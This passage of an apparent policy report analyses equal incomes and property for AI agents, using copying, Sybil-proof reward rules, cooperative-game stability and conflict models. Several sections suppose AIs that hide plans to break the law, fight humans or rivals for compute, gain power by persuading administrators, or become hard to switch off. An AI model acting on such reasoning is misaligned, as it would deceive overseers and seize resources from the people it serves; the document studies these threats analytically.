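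Critics reply that property wouldn't remove the motive to deceive, because some AIs will want something illegal whatever limits society sets. An AI that could get even more paperclips by breaking the law would still consider doing so, and would hide its plans.

Supporters also argue that people have a stake in AIs respecting property. If AIs end up doing most of the work, people will live on savings, shares and tax-funded payments, all of which are worthless unless property law survives. AIs that owned property would have a reason to protect that law. But they might protect it without protecting the taxes that fund payments to people.

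Salib and Goldstein accept that the bargain would break down if humans had nothing useful to offer. Whether they do depends partly on what the AI is short of. If it lacks chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, every person it keeps alive uses energy it needs. An AI powerful enough to defeat humanity easily would also have little reason to trade.

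A more basic objection is that AIs don't want anything and so would not respond to incentives. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that an agent doesn't need feelings to have goals. If it consistently acts in ways that bring about a particular result, people can predict how it will respond when circumstances change. This seems right, but a payment still has to serve the agent's actual goals. When Zhang and Shang made energy useless in their simulated worlds, agents kept competing for control over who could earn it. So it may be hard to predict what a payment would change.

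### Why a stake need not be equal

The safety argument is a reason to give AIs something to lose, but not to give them all the same amount. Contract rights would probably lead to unequal incomes, because an AI that could develop vaccines would earn far more than one that could only summarise documents.

Salib and Goldstein also describe a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that humans and AIs would each have a 50 percent chance of winning. Fighting would be worth 40 percent of the original resources to each side on average, so both should prefer an equal split. But if the AIs had only a 10 percent chance, fighting would be worth 8 percent to them and 72 percent to humans. Humans would then do better by fighting than by splitting equally, while the AIs would accept 10 percent, so the share that keeps the peace depends on how strong each side is.

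An argument for equal incomes needs the further premise that each AI has an equal claim. Dworkin's auction relies on the principle that a government owes equal concern to everyone under its authority. Salib and Goldstein base their case only on how AIs behave. They avoid any such principle for AIs because philosophers and scientists disagree about what would give an AI moral status.

A guaranteed payment could also give AIs more bargaining power. An AI about to run out of compute has to accept almost any offer of work, while one with a secure supply can turn down bad terms. But an income floor would also achieve this, and would usually cost less than paying everyone.

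### Income, endowment, capital share or floor

In an invented example, a slow agent earns 2 units of compute a day and a fast agent earns 12. Each needs 5 units a day to keep running, and neither has savings.

| | Slow agent has | Fast agent has | Cost of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 2 a day | 12 a day | None |
| Income of 5 a day each | 7 a day | 17 a day | 10 a day |
| Floor of 5 a day | 5 a day | 12 a day | 3 a day |
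| Endowment of 50 each | 2 a day, plus 50 at the start | 12 a day, plus 50 at the start | 100 once |
| Equal shares in a data centre that yields 10 a day | 7 a day | 17 a day | The data centre |

An endowment gives both agents the same start, but the slow agent uses 3 units a day more than it earns and runs out on day 17. Equal endowments therefore work better for a single auction or a short project than for an agent that has to keep running. Tomašev and colleagues suggest issuing new credits from time to time, which would make the endowment more like an income.

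The floor is the cheapest way to keep the slow agent running, but it weakens the agent's reason to work. If the slow agent doubled its earnings to 4 units, its top-up would fall from 3 units to 1 and it would still have 5. Whoever paid for the floor would also have to know what each agent earned, and agents could hide some of their earnings. An equal income avoids both problems because every agent gets the same payment and keeps everything it earns on top.

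Shares in the data centre pay the same as the income as long as the data centre yields 10 units a day. If its output halved, each agent's payment would fall to 2.5 units and the slow agent would no longer have enough. But the agents would gain if output rose, so they have a reason to want the data centre to do well.

The two arrangements also differ in who controls the capital. Trammell and Ho rank schemes for people by how much control they give. A basic income gives citizens little control beyond their right to vote for the government that taxes companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives them somewhat more, because the state can vote as a shareholder. People who own shares directly can cast their own votes and still receive dividends if the company moves abroad. Citizens would have the most control if they had switches that could shut down the machines they own. Stronger control could make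 people's support more secure.

The same security would carry a greater risk for AIs. Humans can stop an income at any time, so an AI that depends on one has reason to worry about the future. An AI that owns its own servers has a more reliable stake in peace, but it is also harder to switch off if it turns out to be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts could recognise an AI's property only as long as it didn't use its wealth to become better at harming people. This condition would work only while humans were strong enough to enforce it.

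An agent might also turn its basic income into an endowment by selling its future payments. If it expected its owner to replace it within a month, it would have a strong reason to sell them for compute it could use now. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could limit borrowing against a basic income to keep people from impoverishing their future selves. A similar limit for agents could prevent this conversion.

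## How copying, unequal needs and growth affect an equal income

An agent that copies itself harms every other recipient, because each copy can claim a share, whereas selling future payments mostly harms the seller. Even without copying, the same payment would buy some agents much less thinking than others, and a fixed payment would matter less as other agents grew rich.

### What copying does to a shared pot

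Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 agents share 1,000 hours of compute a day equally, so each gets 100. One agent then makes 90 copies of itself. There are now 100 recipients with 10 hours each, and the copier and its copies together hold 910 hours. The other nine agents have each lost 90 percent of their income without doing anything differently.

Whoever runs the scheme could instead promise every recipient 100 hours. The nine would keep their income, but the total would rise from 1,000 hours to 10,000, and the copier would have an incentive to keep making copies. Shulman and Bostrom foresee this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) for a basic income that people share with digital minds, meaning AIs whose interests matter morally. If those minds multiply quickly, the government either runs out of money or cuts the payment below what a person needs to live.

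How far copying goes depends on who decides. Suppose every agent needs 1 hour a day just to run. Call an original agent and its copies a family. If a family has *k* members and there are *m* other recipients, the compute it has left after running costs is

1,000 × *k*/(*k* + *m*) − *k*

| | Recipients | Hours each | Spare hours per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| One agent makes 90 copies | 100 | 10 | 819 for the copier's, 9 for each other |
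| Every family picks its best size | 900 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Each copy decides for itself | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, each family stops at 90 members. One more copy would collect slightly more than its running cost, but it would also reduce the payments to its 90 relatives, leaving the family worse off overall. A copy that decides for itself ignores that loss and makes another copy whenever the payment exceeds the running cost, so copying continues until the income covers only running costs.

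All ten families are worse off in the third row than in the first. They spend 900 of the 1,000 hours keeping recipients running, and most of those recipients exist only to collect a payment. But no family can gain by making fewer copies on its own.

### Hanson's emulated minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied similar reasoning to the wages of "uploads", software models of particular human brains that would behave like the originals. In his example, an upload works as a contract lawyer, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could start in debt and pay for its own hardware out of its earnings.

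Uploads who reason this way keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest level they would accept. Hanson thought a few such uploads would be enough to bring down the wages of all contract lawyers, a large share of whom would then be copies of one person. He later told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would equal the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and there are 10,000 copies, each copy has to earn back only $100.

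Hanson calls this outcome "Malthusian" in a passage of his book that Econlib quotes. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

An equal income would weaken one of the limits on copying in Hanson's account. He expected uploads who copied themselves recklessly to lose out in the long run, because they would hold less wealth than uploads who copied only when it was profitable. If every copy received an income, reckless copying would be profitable until that income fell to the cost of running a copy. Hanson also thought some people would refuse to make copies that had to live in poverty. The owner of an AI agent might be willing to do so, and can start another copy regardless of what the agent prefers.

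Payments from a fixed pot would also fall faster than wages, because a new worker adds to output and a new claimant may not. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model in which

output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. A worker's wage equals the output one more worker would add. If *a* is 0.6 and the number of workers doubles while nothing else changes, wages fall by 24 percent and an equal payment from a fixed pot falls by 50 percent.

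The Epoch AI essay argues that competition could eventually push wages down to what AIs cost to run, which may be far less than a person needs for food. It also acknowledges that rapid innovation could keep wages high for many years. Similarly, a fund tied to output could pay each claimant a steady income as long as output grew at least as fast as the number of claimants. That condition would be hard to meet, because software can be copied as quickly as its owners can find chips to run it on.

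Short-lived copies create another difficulty. Most of the emulated minds in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* are temporary copies that disappear after a short task. If a scheme paid every agent running at noon, owners would start extra copies just before noon to collect more payments. To prevent this, the scheme would have to pay by the hour or require agents to exist for some minimum time.

### A theorem about splitting and merging

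An agent can collect extra payments without copying itself by opening 90 more accounts and posing as 91 agents. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Bitcoin had to deal with this problem from the start because anyone can open as many accounts as they like. Its miners are computers that compete to solve puzzles for a reward.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which ways of dividing such a reward have good properties. Each miner *i* contributes computing power *h*(*i*), a positive whole number. A rule looks at all the contributions and sets each miner's expected share of one unit of reward. Chen and colleagues consider five requirements:

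- *Non-negativity*: no miner's reward is below zero.
- *Symmetry*: reordering the miners reorders their rewards in the same way, so rewards depend on contributions and not on names.
- *Strong budget balance*: the rewards always add up to exactly 1.
- *Sybil-proofness*: if a miner replaces itself with several accounts whose contributions total no more than its own, their combined reward is no larger than the reward it had alone.
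- *Weak collusion-proofness*: if several miners merge into one that contributes no more than their total, and they divide its reward in proportion to what each contributed, at least one of them gets no more than before.

They prove that only one rule meets all five if miners care only about their average reward:

share of miner *i* = *h*(*i*) / total contributions

Suppose miner A contributes 3 units and miner B contributes 1. If A split itself into three accounts of 1 unit, symmetry and strong budget balance would give each of the four identical accounts a quarter, so A would collect three quarters in total. If the rule paid A less than that as a single miner, A would gain by splitting. If it paid A more, three separate miners with 1 unit each would gain by merging. A must therefore receive exactly three quarters, its share of the contributions. The proof by Chen and colleagues extends this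 argument step by step to any number of miners.

The next table shows how other rules fail. Two miners contribute 2 units each, and one of them then splits its contribution between two accounts.

| Rewards in proportion to | Its share with one account | Its share with two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 50% | 67% |
| Square root of contribution | 50% | 59% |
| Contribution | 50% | 50% |
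| Square of contribution | 50% | 33% |

Miners gain by splitting into several accounts under the first two rules but lose by it under the last, where two small miners would gain by merging. An equal share per account meets all the requirements except Sybil-proofness.

Proportional rewards are arguably the most common kind in blockchain systems, according to *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022), which builds on the theorem.

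### What carries over to incomes

An agent can't increase a proportional share by copying itself, because copying doesn't create more of the resource on which the share is based. A miner with 91 accounts has no more computing power than it had with one. If several agents contributed chips to a shared data centre and divided its output in proportion to the chips each contributed, none would gain by copying itself.

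But this rule defeats the purpose of a basic income. An agent with three times as many chips would get three times the payment, and an agent with no chips would get nothing.

An unconditional income does not depend on contribution, so nothing distinguishes one claimant from another. Symmetry and strong budget balance then require an equal split, which lets an agent collect more by copying itself. The scheme could hold back part of the budget, but to ensure that no agent ever gains from copying, it would have to at least halve the payment each time another claimant joined. If ten agents received 100 hours each, the payment would fall to at most 50 hours when an eleventh joined, and to less than a tenth of an hour by the twentieth. An agent would gain nothing by copying itself, but it could still wipe out most of the other agents' income with a few copies.

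Chen and colleagues assume that the system sees only accounts and contributions, and can't tell who is behind an account. An organisation that knew which accounts belonged to the same agent could pay each agent equally, however many accounts it had. Equal incomes therefore depend on reliable information about who the recipients are.

Bitcoin gives each reward to a single winner, so a small miner might wait years for one. Most miners would rather receive small amounts often, so they form pools and share their winnings. Chen and colleagues also prove that if one winner takes everything and miners dislike risk, no rule that ever pays anything can be symmetric, Sybil-proof and even weakly collusion-proof without overspending. Dividing every reward into fixed fractions solves the problem. By the same logic, distributing compute by lottery would encourage agents to pool their claims, while distributing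 it in regular shares would not.

### Four ways to stop copying from paying

A scheme could pay one income per principal. In the first example, the copier's principal would still receive 100 hours however many agents it ran. This works well if the principals are people, because governments already have ways to identify them. If companies count as principals, the scheme would have to trace every company to its human owners, because an owner could register 90 subsidiaries as easily as an agent could make 90 copies. Paying per principal doesn't cover an AI with an income of its own, because it has no principal.

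Governments could also limit copying. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a basic income shared with digital minds would need rules on reproduction even in the short run. In their 2020 paper, they imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect governments would ration permits or make parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, and they think similar limits on digital minds could be acceptable.

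If savings earn 10 percent a period, a bond of 10 hours would cover a copy's running cost of 1 hour indefinitely. But the bond would have to replace the copy's equal income, because if the copy received both, its creator could still profit from making it.

Permits and bonds don't work if owners can make copies in secret. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest an AI inspector that reports any crime it finds and then erases its memory of everything else, although they note that cryptography could make some activity easier to hide. Hanson doubted that bans would hold without agreement among countries, and expected some covert copying even under a world government. He preferred a tax on copies. A tax at least as large as the payment each copy collected would remove the profit from copying, but the government would still have to find the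 copies.

Copies could also share one income. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share its voting power with them, and the same idea works for payments. The copier and its 90 copies would divide 100 hours, getting about 1.1 hours each, and the other nine agents would keep 100 each.

This rule requires a record of which agents descend from which, and a definition of a copy. Millions of agents with different owners and tasks may run on one commercial model, and they would all have to live on one income if sharing a model made them copies. But if any small difference made agents separate, a copier could get each copy its own income by changing one line of its instructions. The rule is also hard on the copies, which didn't choose to exist. If the family grew beyond 100 members, each would receive less than the hour it needed to run.

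Proof of identity would deal with false accounts directly, but it needs something that each recipient has exactly one of. A passport office can check a person's face or fingerprint. Software can prove that it holds a secret key, but it can hold a thousand keys. A chip with a built-in key is harder to fake, but if the scheme paid one income per chip, an owner with 1,000 chips would collect 1,000 incomes. As under the proportional rule, those who already own the most hardware would receive the most.

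Identity checks also have to work when an agent has been stolen. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies. A thief who stole an agent together with its keys could claim its income, and a check on the keys alone would not detect the theft.

Paying per human principal requires the least new technology of the four options. The others require someone to monitor what happens inside other people's computers, or to decide when two pieces of software count as separate recipients.

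### When equal money buys unequal thinking

Even without copying, equal incomes would not give agents equal amounts of thinking. In the simulated society that Hansen and colleagues built, the energy needed per token rises with the square root of model size. A grant of 300 units of energy therefore covers 10,000 tokens for a model with 4 billion parameters, about 6,670 for one with 9 billion, and only 2,000 for one with 100 billion.

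The economist Amartya Sen made the related point that the same amount of money lets some people do more than others. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than a neighbour to get around the same town. Sen thought that anyone concerned with equality should consider what people are able to do and be, not just what they have.

Suppose a scheme has 600 units to divide between a model of size 4 and a model of size 9.

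| | Size 4 | Size 9 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money (300 and 300) | 10,000 | 6,670 | 16,670 |
| Equal tokens (240 and 360) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Everything to the cheaper model | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

A scheme that compensates for need gives more to the expensive model, while one designed to produce as many tokens as possible gives it nothing. Shulman and Bostrom see the same conflict in dividing resources between people and digital minds. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, allocating energy where it does the most good would strongly favour the digital minds.

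Giving agents equal numbers of tokens would not make them able to accomplish equal amounts. A larger model may solve a problem in fewer tokens, or it may just write more, as the larger models did in The Energy Society. To equalise what agents could accomplish, a scheme would have to measure their performance and give the most tokens to the worst performers.

Sen's argument also changes when somebody chooses the need. A company chooses which model to run, unlike a person who needs a wheelchair. If the scheme compensated for size, the company would have a reason to use a bigger model than the job required. An AI with its own income has a better claim to compensation because it didn't choose its size. But its developer did, and could design expensive models to attract larger payments.

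Developers could also create minds with arbitrarily small needs. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind whose only wish is that someone press a particular red button at least once. An equal income would give this mind as much money as a mind that wanted to cure a disease, even though the first mind would have no use for the money once someone had pressed the button.

A digital mind's speed may have little effect on the total amount of thinking a monthly income buys, because running faster takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Hanson that the cost would at first rise roughly in line with speed. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person would experience the month between two payments as about 83 years, but it would use up its income early unless it slowed down or received smaller payments more often.

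### When other agents' wealth grows

Suppose one agent owns 1,000 units of computing capacity, which earn 10 percent a period, and reinvests everything it earns. A second agent owns nothing and receives a fixed income of 100 units a period. Both have the same income at first. After 25 periods, the first agent owns about 10,830 units and earns about 1,080 a period, nearly eleven times the second agent's income.

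If the second agent didn't have to spend anything, it could keep up by investing every payment at the same 10 percent. After 25 periods it would own about 9,830 units, still 1,000 fewer than the first agent. A fixed income falls behind because its recipient spends it to stay running while the other agent saves.

Falling behind may not matter if prices stay the same, since 100 units will buy as much in period 25 as in period 1. But the agents may be bidding for the same scarce compute. If total spending on compute grows by 10 percent a period and supply by 4 percent, the price rises by nearly 6 percent a period. After 25 periods, the price is about four times as high, and the fixed income buys about a quarter as much compute.

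Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar conclusion about people in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect a basic income fixed in money terms to become irrelevant quickly in a growing economy, and suggest indexing it to a measure such as total output or the total capital stock.

They also argue that an equal payment by itself does not reduce inequality. Adding the same amount to every income leaves the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, unchanged. The table applies this to the two agents from the start of this report, which have 10 and 90 units.

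| | Incomes | Variance | Variance relative to the mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 10 and 90 | 1,600 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 50 each from outside | 60 and 140 | 1,600 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 50% tax, shared equally | 30 and 70 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The claim is correct for ordinary variance, but Growiec and colleagues' formula divides each income by the average. An outside payment raises the average, so inequality falls on their measure, from 0.64 to 0.16 in this example. They acknowledge that the Gini coefficient would change "slightly", but here it halves. Whether equal payments reduce inequality therefore depends on whether inequality is measured by the absolute gap between incomes or by their ratio.

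The result depends on who pays. When the agents fund the payments through a 50 percent tax on their incomes, the variance falls by three quarters. An equal levy on both agents would only give each its own money back.

Growiec and colleagues also consider which taxes would keep up with economic growth. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the main limit on output and earns nearly all the income. AI software's share shrinks toward zero, so a tax on tokens would eventually raise very little relative to the economy, while a tax on income from chips and robots would keep up with growth. The paper deals only with incomes for people, but an income for agents would also need a lasting source of money.

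Capital shares would not need indexing, but Growiec and colleagues warn that the scheme would stop reducing inequality if recipients could sell or accumulate the shares.

An indexed income can also slow the growth it depends on. Suppose a 20 percent tax on the first agent's return funds the second agent's income. The income starts at 20 units a period, and the first agent's capital grows by 8 percent a period instead of 10. After 25 periods, the first agent owns about 6,850 units instead of 10,830, but the second agent receives about 137 units a period instead of the 20 it would get from a fixed income.

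Indexing offers little protection against copying. If the pot grows by 10 percent a period while the number of recipients doubles, each payment still falls by 45 percent.

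## Whether unequal power makes an equal income unstable

Agents differ in strength as well as in size and speed. An agent has no selfish reason to stay in a scheme that pays everyone the same if it could earn more on its own, or to respect the other agents' shares if it could seize them. On this view, equal incomes would last only among agents of roughly equal power.

An agent that leaves gets only what it can make without the others, while an agent that takes by force can live off what the others make. Economists have separate models for these two threats.

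### When a strong agent would do better alone

Game theorists study the threat to leave using the core, a concept that *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games (2025)* credits to Gillies in 1959. The core is the set of ways to divide a joint product so that no group could get more by leaving and working on its own.

In this invented example, agents A, B and C work for three different companies and can pool their compute and data.

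| Who works together | They make | Per member | They get from an equal split | They get from 60, 30 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| B or C alone | 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| A with B, or A with C | 90 | 45 | 80 | 90 |
| B with C | 25 | 12.5 | 80 | 60 |
| All three | 120 | 40 | 120 | 120 |

An equal split gives each agent 40. A makes 60 alone, so its company withdraws A, leaving B and C with only 25 between them. If A instead gets 60 and B and C get 30 each, every agent and every pair receives at least as much as it could make separately, so the division is in the core.

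B and C can't get more than 30 each in a stable division. If B got 31, A and C would have only 89 between them and could make 90 by leaving together. B and C could also get much less, since a division that gave A 95 and left 25 for the two of them would still be in the core. An equal division is therefore unstable here, but a stable division doesn't have to be the most unequal one.

An equal split is in the core only if no group makes more per member than the whole does. For a group *S* with *s* of the *n* agents, where *v* is what a group can make, *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs (2026)* writes the test as

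*s* × *v*(everyone)/*n* ≥ *v*(*S*)

A makes 60 by itself, so an equal split would hold only if all three together made at least 180. If they made 200, each would get 66.7 and the split would hold, even though A would still be six times as productive as B.

How much a group can make may also depend on how the others respond. In the same paper, a group can assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might organise after it leaves. If A thought B and C would become serious competitors after it left, 60 would be too optimistic a forecast and A might settle for less.

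### The most equal division that lasts

Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, asked how equal a society could be without driving any group to leave. They imagined people who believe in equality when they write the rules but act selfishly afterwards. Their answer is simplest for convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. The example above is convex. A adds 60 when it works alone, 80 when it joins B, and 95 when it joins both other agents.

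In a convex game, the method starts with the group that makes the most per member and pays each member that amount. It then repeats the step with what the remaining agents add to the total. A is paid 60 first. B and C together add another 60, so they get 30 each. Dutta and Ray prove that this division is more equal than any other in the core.

A better-known rule, the Shapley value, pays each agent the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the agents could join. In the example, A gets 78.3 and the others get 20.8 each. That division is also in the core, but Lim (2026) shows in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* that paying agents by this rule as they join can give them a reason to delay. If each agent receives what it adds when it joins, A gets 60 for joining first and 95 for joining last. A therefore waits, and B and C have reason to wait too. Lim shows that a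 different payment schedule can remove the incentive to wait, provided agents sometimes have to pay in.

Divisions in the core give nothing to an agent that adds nothing. Suppose two agents make 90 together and a third contributes nothing to any group. The productive pair could leave with the whole 90, so no division that pays the third agent anything is in the core. Lim examines a similar case under a rule that shares part of each gain equally among existing members. The unproductive agent receives a payment, and the pair gets less than it could make alone. An unconditional income exists largely to support recipients in the third agent's position, so voluntary cooperation among selfish agents isn't enough to sustain it.

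### When a strong agent can take what it wants

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, replace property rights with strength. Everyone in their model knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds without losing anything in the process. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything it could take. Under standard assumptions, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns choosing goods, strongest first.

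Suppose three agents have 100 hours of compute between them, and stronger agents can take hours from weaker ones. The strongest can use 50 hours, the next 40 and the weakest 30, so they end up with 50, 40 and 10. If somebody gave each an equal income of 33.3 hours, the stronger agents would take the hours they still wanted, restoring the old division. Piccione remarks that if nobody can redistribute power in the jungle, nobody can redistribute resources either.

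This outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, because no agent could gain without another losing. Textbooks often cite the same property in favour of competitive markets, and Rubinstein intended the comparison partly as a criticism of that habit. In one example, the merchant with the most gold buys the house that the strongest agent would have seized. Both outcomes can be efficient even if the original distribution of gold or strength was unfair.

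The weakest agent gets 10 hours only because the other two have had enough. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that everyone's consumption has a limit, and acknowledge that otherwise the strongest agent would take everything. That assumption is reasonable for food but much less so for compute, since an agent with an open-ended goal could use every hour it got.

Power in this model can be rank, seniority or the ability to persuade, as well as violence, according to *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024), a book chapter that restates the model. An AI agent could gain such power by controlling the software that schedules jobs, or by persuading an administrator to raise its quota.

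### When fighting costs something

Real fights use up resources, and the stronger side sometimes loses. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses a standard formula for a contest between two sides that spend C1 and C2:

p1/p2 = (C1/C2)^*m*

Here p1 and p2 are each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, and *m* measures how decisive spending is. A side that outspends its rival three to one wins 63 percent if *m* is 0.5, 75 percent if *m* is 1, and 90 percent if *m* is 2. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya identify four ways to derive contest formulas, and this one follows from all four.

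Even a strong agent has some reason to share, because fighting uses up resources. In the next table, A and B compete for 100 units of compute, with *m* equal to 1. Each unit A spends has more effect than each unit B spends, perhaps because A is better at finding security flaws. Each agent spends the amount that gives it the best result.

| A's advantage per unit | A expects, after costs | B expects, after costs | Spent on fighting | Most A would give B for peace |
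|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 times | 44.4 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| 3 times | 56.3 | 6.3 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| 10 times | 82.6 | 0.8 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

An equal split is worth 50 to each side, and A prefers it to a fight as long as its power advantage is less than about 2.4-fold. Equal incomes can therefore remain stable under a moderate difference in power. With a tenfold advantage, A would give up at most 17.4 units to avoid a fight.

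These figures assume that a peace deal binds both sides. Under the ratio formula, peace can't last without enforcement, because if neither side spends anything, the first to spend even a tiny amount takes the whole prize.

Hirshleifer therefore considers a second formula, which depends on the difference between the two sides' spending:

p1 = 1/(1 + e^(*k*(C2 − C1)))

A side that spends nothing can now keep part of the prize, and a small attack yields only a small gain. With a prize of 100 and *k* at 0.04, neither side gains by spending anything, so each keeps 50. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66 and takes 93 percent of it, while the second spends nothing and keeps 7 percent.

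Hirshleifer thought this formula suited conflicts with places to hide, imperfect information and victors who tire, whereas the ratio formula suits an open battlefield. By analogy, backups that an attacker can't reach and machines with no network connection should make peace among AI agents easier to keep, even if the agents remain unequal.

### When an agent's power is growing

If fighting wastes resources, some division should leave both sides better off than a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the absence of a world government therefore does not by itself explain why states fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, summarises his two main explanations. States may hide their strength or resolve, and may be unable to make promises the other side can trust.

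The problem of trust becomes severe when power shifts. Suppose A and B have 100 hours of compute a day between them for five days. A fight would destroy a tenth of the remaining hours, and the winner would keep the rest. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a fight on the first day, but only a 30 percent chance from the second day on, because B is improving quickly.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
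| A fights on the first day (average) | 315 | 135 |
| Equal incomes for five days | 250 | 250 |
| B promises A 340 hours and keeps the promise | 340 | 160 |
| A takes all of the first day's hours, then B bargains from strength | At most 248 | At least 252 |

Both agents would do better under the promise than in a fight. But by the second day, B could expect to get 252 of the remaining hours by fighting, so it would no longer accept the 160 it had agreed to. A can foresee this, so it attacks first. An equal income fails because A gains by rejecting it on the first day and B would gain by rejecting it on the second.

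Compute makes such promises harder to believe because it is a source of power as well as income. Wikisum, a site with reading notes on political science, summarises Fearon's related point that states can't credibly promise to use the resources they gain in a bargain only for peaceful purposes. An agent might likewise use its income to become stronger. Equal payments could then upset the balance of power if one agent turned compute into strength faster than another.

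AI agents could let each other inspect their code. But an agent whose power is growing has probably been retrained or is rewriting parts of itself, and a promise in the old version's code may not bind the new version.

The forum post applies the argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI and concludes that the commitment problem significantly raises the risk of a pre-emptive war. The parties don't have to be states for the argument to apply, but each must be able to fight for itself. Most AI agents today can't, since a company can switch off an agent that becomes too strong.

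### Whether power affects what is fair

The argument so far concerns whether an equal income would last. A stronger claim is that very unequal parties owe each other no justice at all. In the eighteenth century, Hume imagined in *Of Justice* rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to resist them or make their resentment felt. He thought people should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would not be bound by justice toward them. The creatures could own nothing securely, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

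Hume reasoned that justice exists because it is useful. Rules of property help people who have moderately scarce goods, limited generosity and some ability to hurt each other. If goods were unlimited or everyone loved strangers as themselves, nobody would need the rules. The strong wouldn't need them either if the weak could never cause them trouble.

David Gauthier developed a modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that moral rules are the terms that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain. Each person starts with what they could get without cooperating and gives up a similar fraction of what they could hope to gain. Equality applies only to the gains from cooperation. If A makes 60 alone, B makes 10 alone and they make 90 together, they split the extra 20 equally, so A gets 70 and B gets 20.

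Gauthier did not let threats affect the bargain. His starting point excludes whatever one party gained by making the other worse off, so an agent couldn't steal compute and then bargain from its larger stock. Talent still counts in full. He also accepted that animals and people with severe lifelong disabilities would fall outside a morality of mutual benefit, because others may have nothing to gain from cooperating with them.

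Brian Barry rejected this view in 1978, arguing that people normally regard justice as especially relevant when power is very unequal, because that is when the weak most need its protection. He thought an account of justice that stops applying then fails to serve the purpose of justice.

John Rawls took a position between these two in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Hume, he listed rough equality of powers among the conditions in which questions of justice arise. But he rejected the idea that people deserve whatever their threats can win them. He argued for the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or social position, so nobody could use an advantage to bargain for better terms.

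Martha Nussbaum objected in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Rawls still designed his contract for parties of similar ability and postponed the claims of everyone else. She held that each person is entitled, as a matter of dignity, to a minimum level of certain capabilities, whether or not others profit from cooperating with them. A modified form of her theory also covers animals.

Barry and Nussbaum have the stronger argument, at least about fairness. Hume's premise explains why the strong might ignore the weak, but ignoring them could still be unjust. Even if A ought to accept 40, as Barry argues, A can still leave with 60. The entitlement gives other people a reason to stop A or to compensate B and C, but someone has to act on that reason.

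Jaffray and Mongin (2003) make the same distinction about Dutta and Ray's work. The aim of equality is a value judgment, while the ability of groups to walk away is a fact that limits how far a society can pursue equality. So a division of 60, 30 and 30 may be the wisest without being the fairest. The philosopher G. A. Cohen compared such cases to paying a kidnapper. Parents may be right to pay because their child will come home only if they do, but the kidnapper is responsible for creating that condition.

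The philosophical replies also apply only to recipients with claims of their own. An agent that merely serves a user has none, and its weakness doesn't reduce the user's claim. An AI that could suffer or had interests of its own would be closer to the case Barry and Nussbaum had in mind.

### What could make an equal income last

In the original example, a fine of a little more than 20 units for leaving would be enough to keep A in an equal scheme. The enforcer has to be stronger than A to collect it. Among ordinary commercial agents, courts and principals already have that strength, and the companies could write the fine into a contract.

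Hume argued that differences in skill and effort would quickly break any equality of possessions, and that preventing this would take constant surveillance and an authority likely to become a tyranny. He held this view even though he accepted that unequal wealth takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich. His objection is weaker against an equal income, because agents may keep different amounts afterwards, but the enforcer would still have to watch for theft and for agents that left without paying.

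*From Jungle to Civilized Economy* describes a model in which a stable exchange economy develops from anarchy without a regulator. But the agents start trading from a division of resources they bargained for under anarchy, so peace does not make their holdings equal.

Repeated dealings help deter theft. Suppose three agents would each make 10 a round alone and 40 a round by sharing equally. One of them could take all 120 once, but the others would then exclude it, leaving it with 10 a round. It earns more by sharing if the chance of another round is above about 73 percent. But repetition gives an agent like A no reason to stay, because A makes 60 a round alone and so loses 20 in every round it accepts a share of 40.

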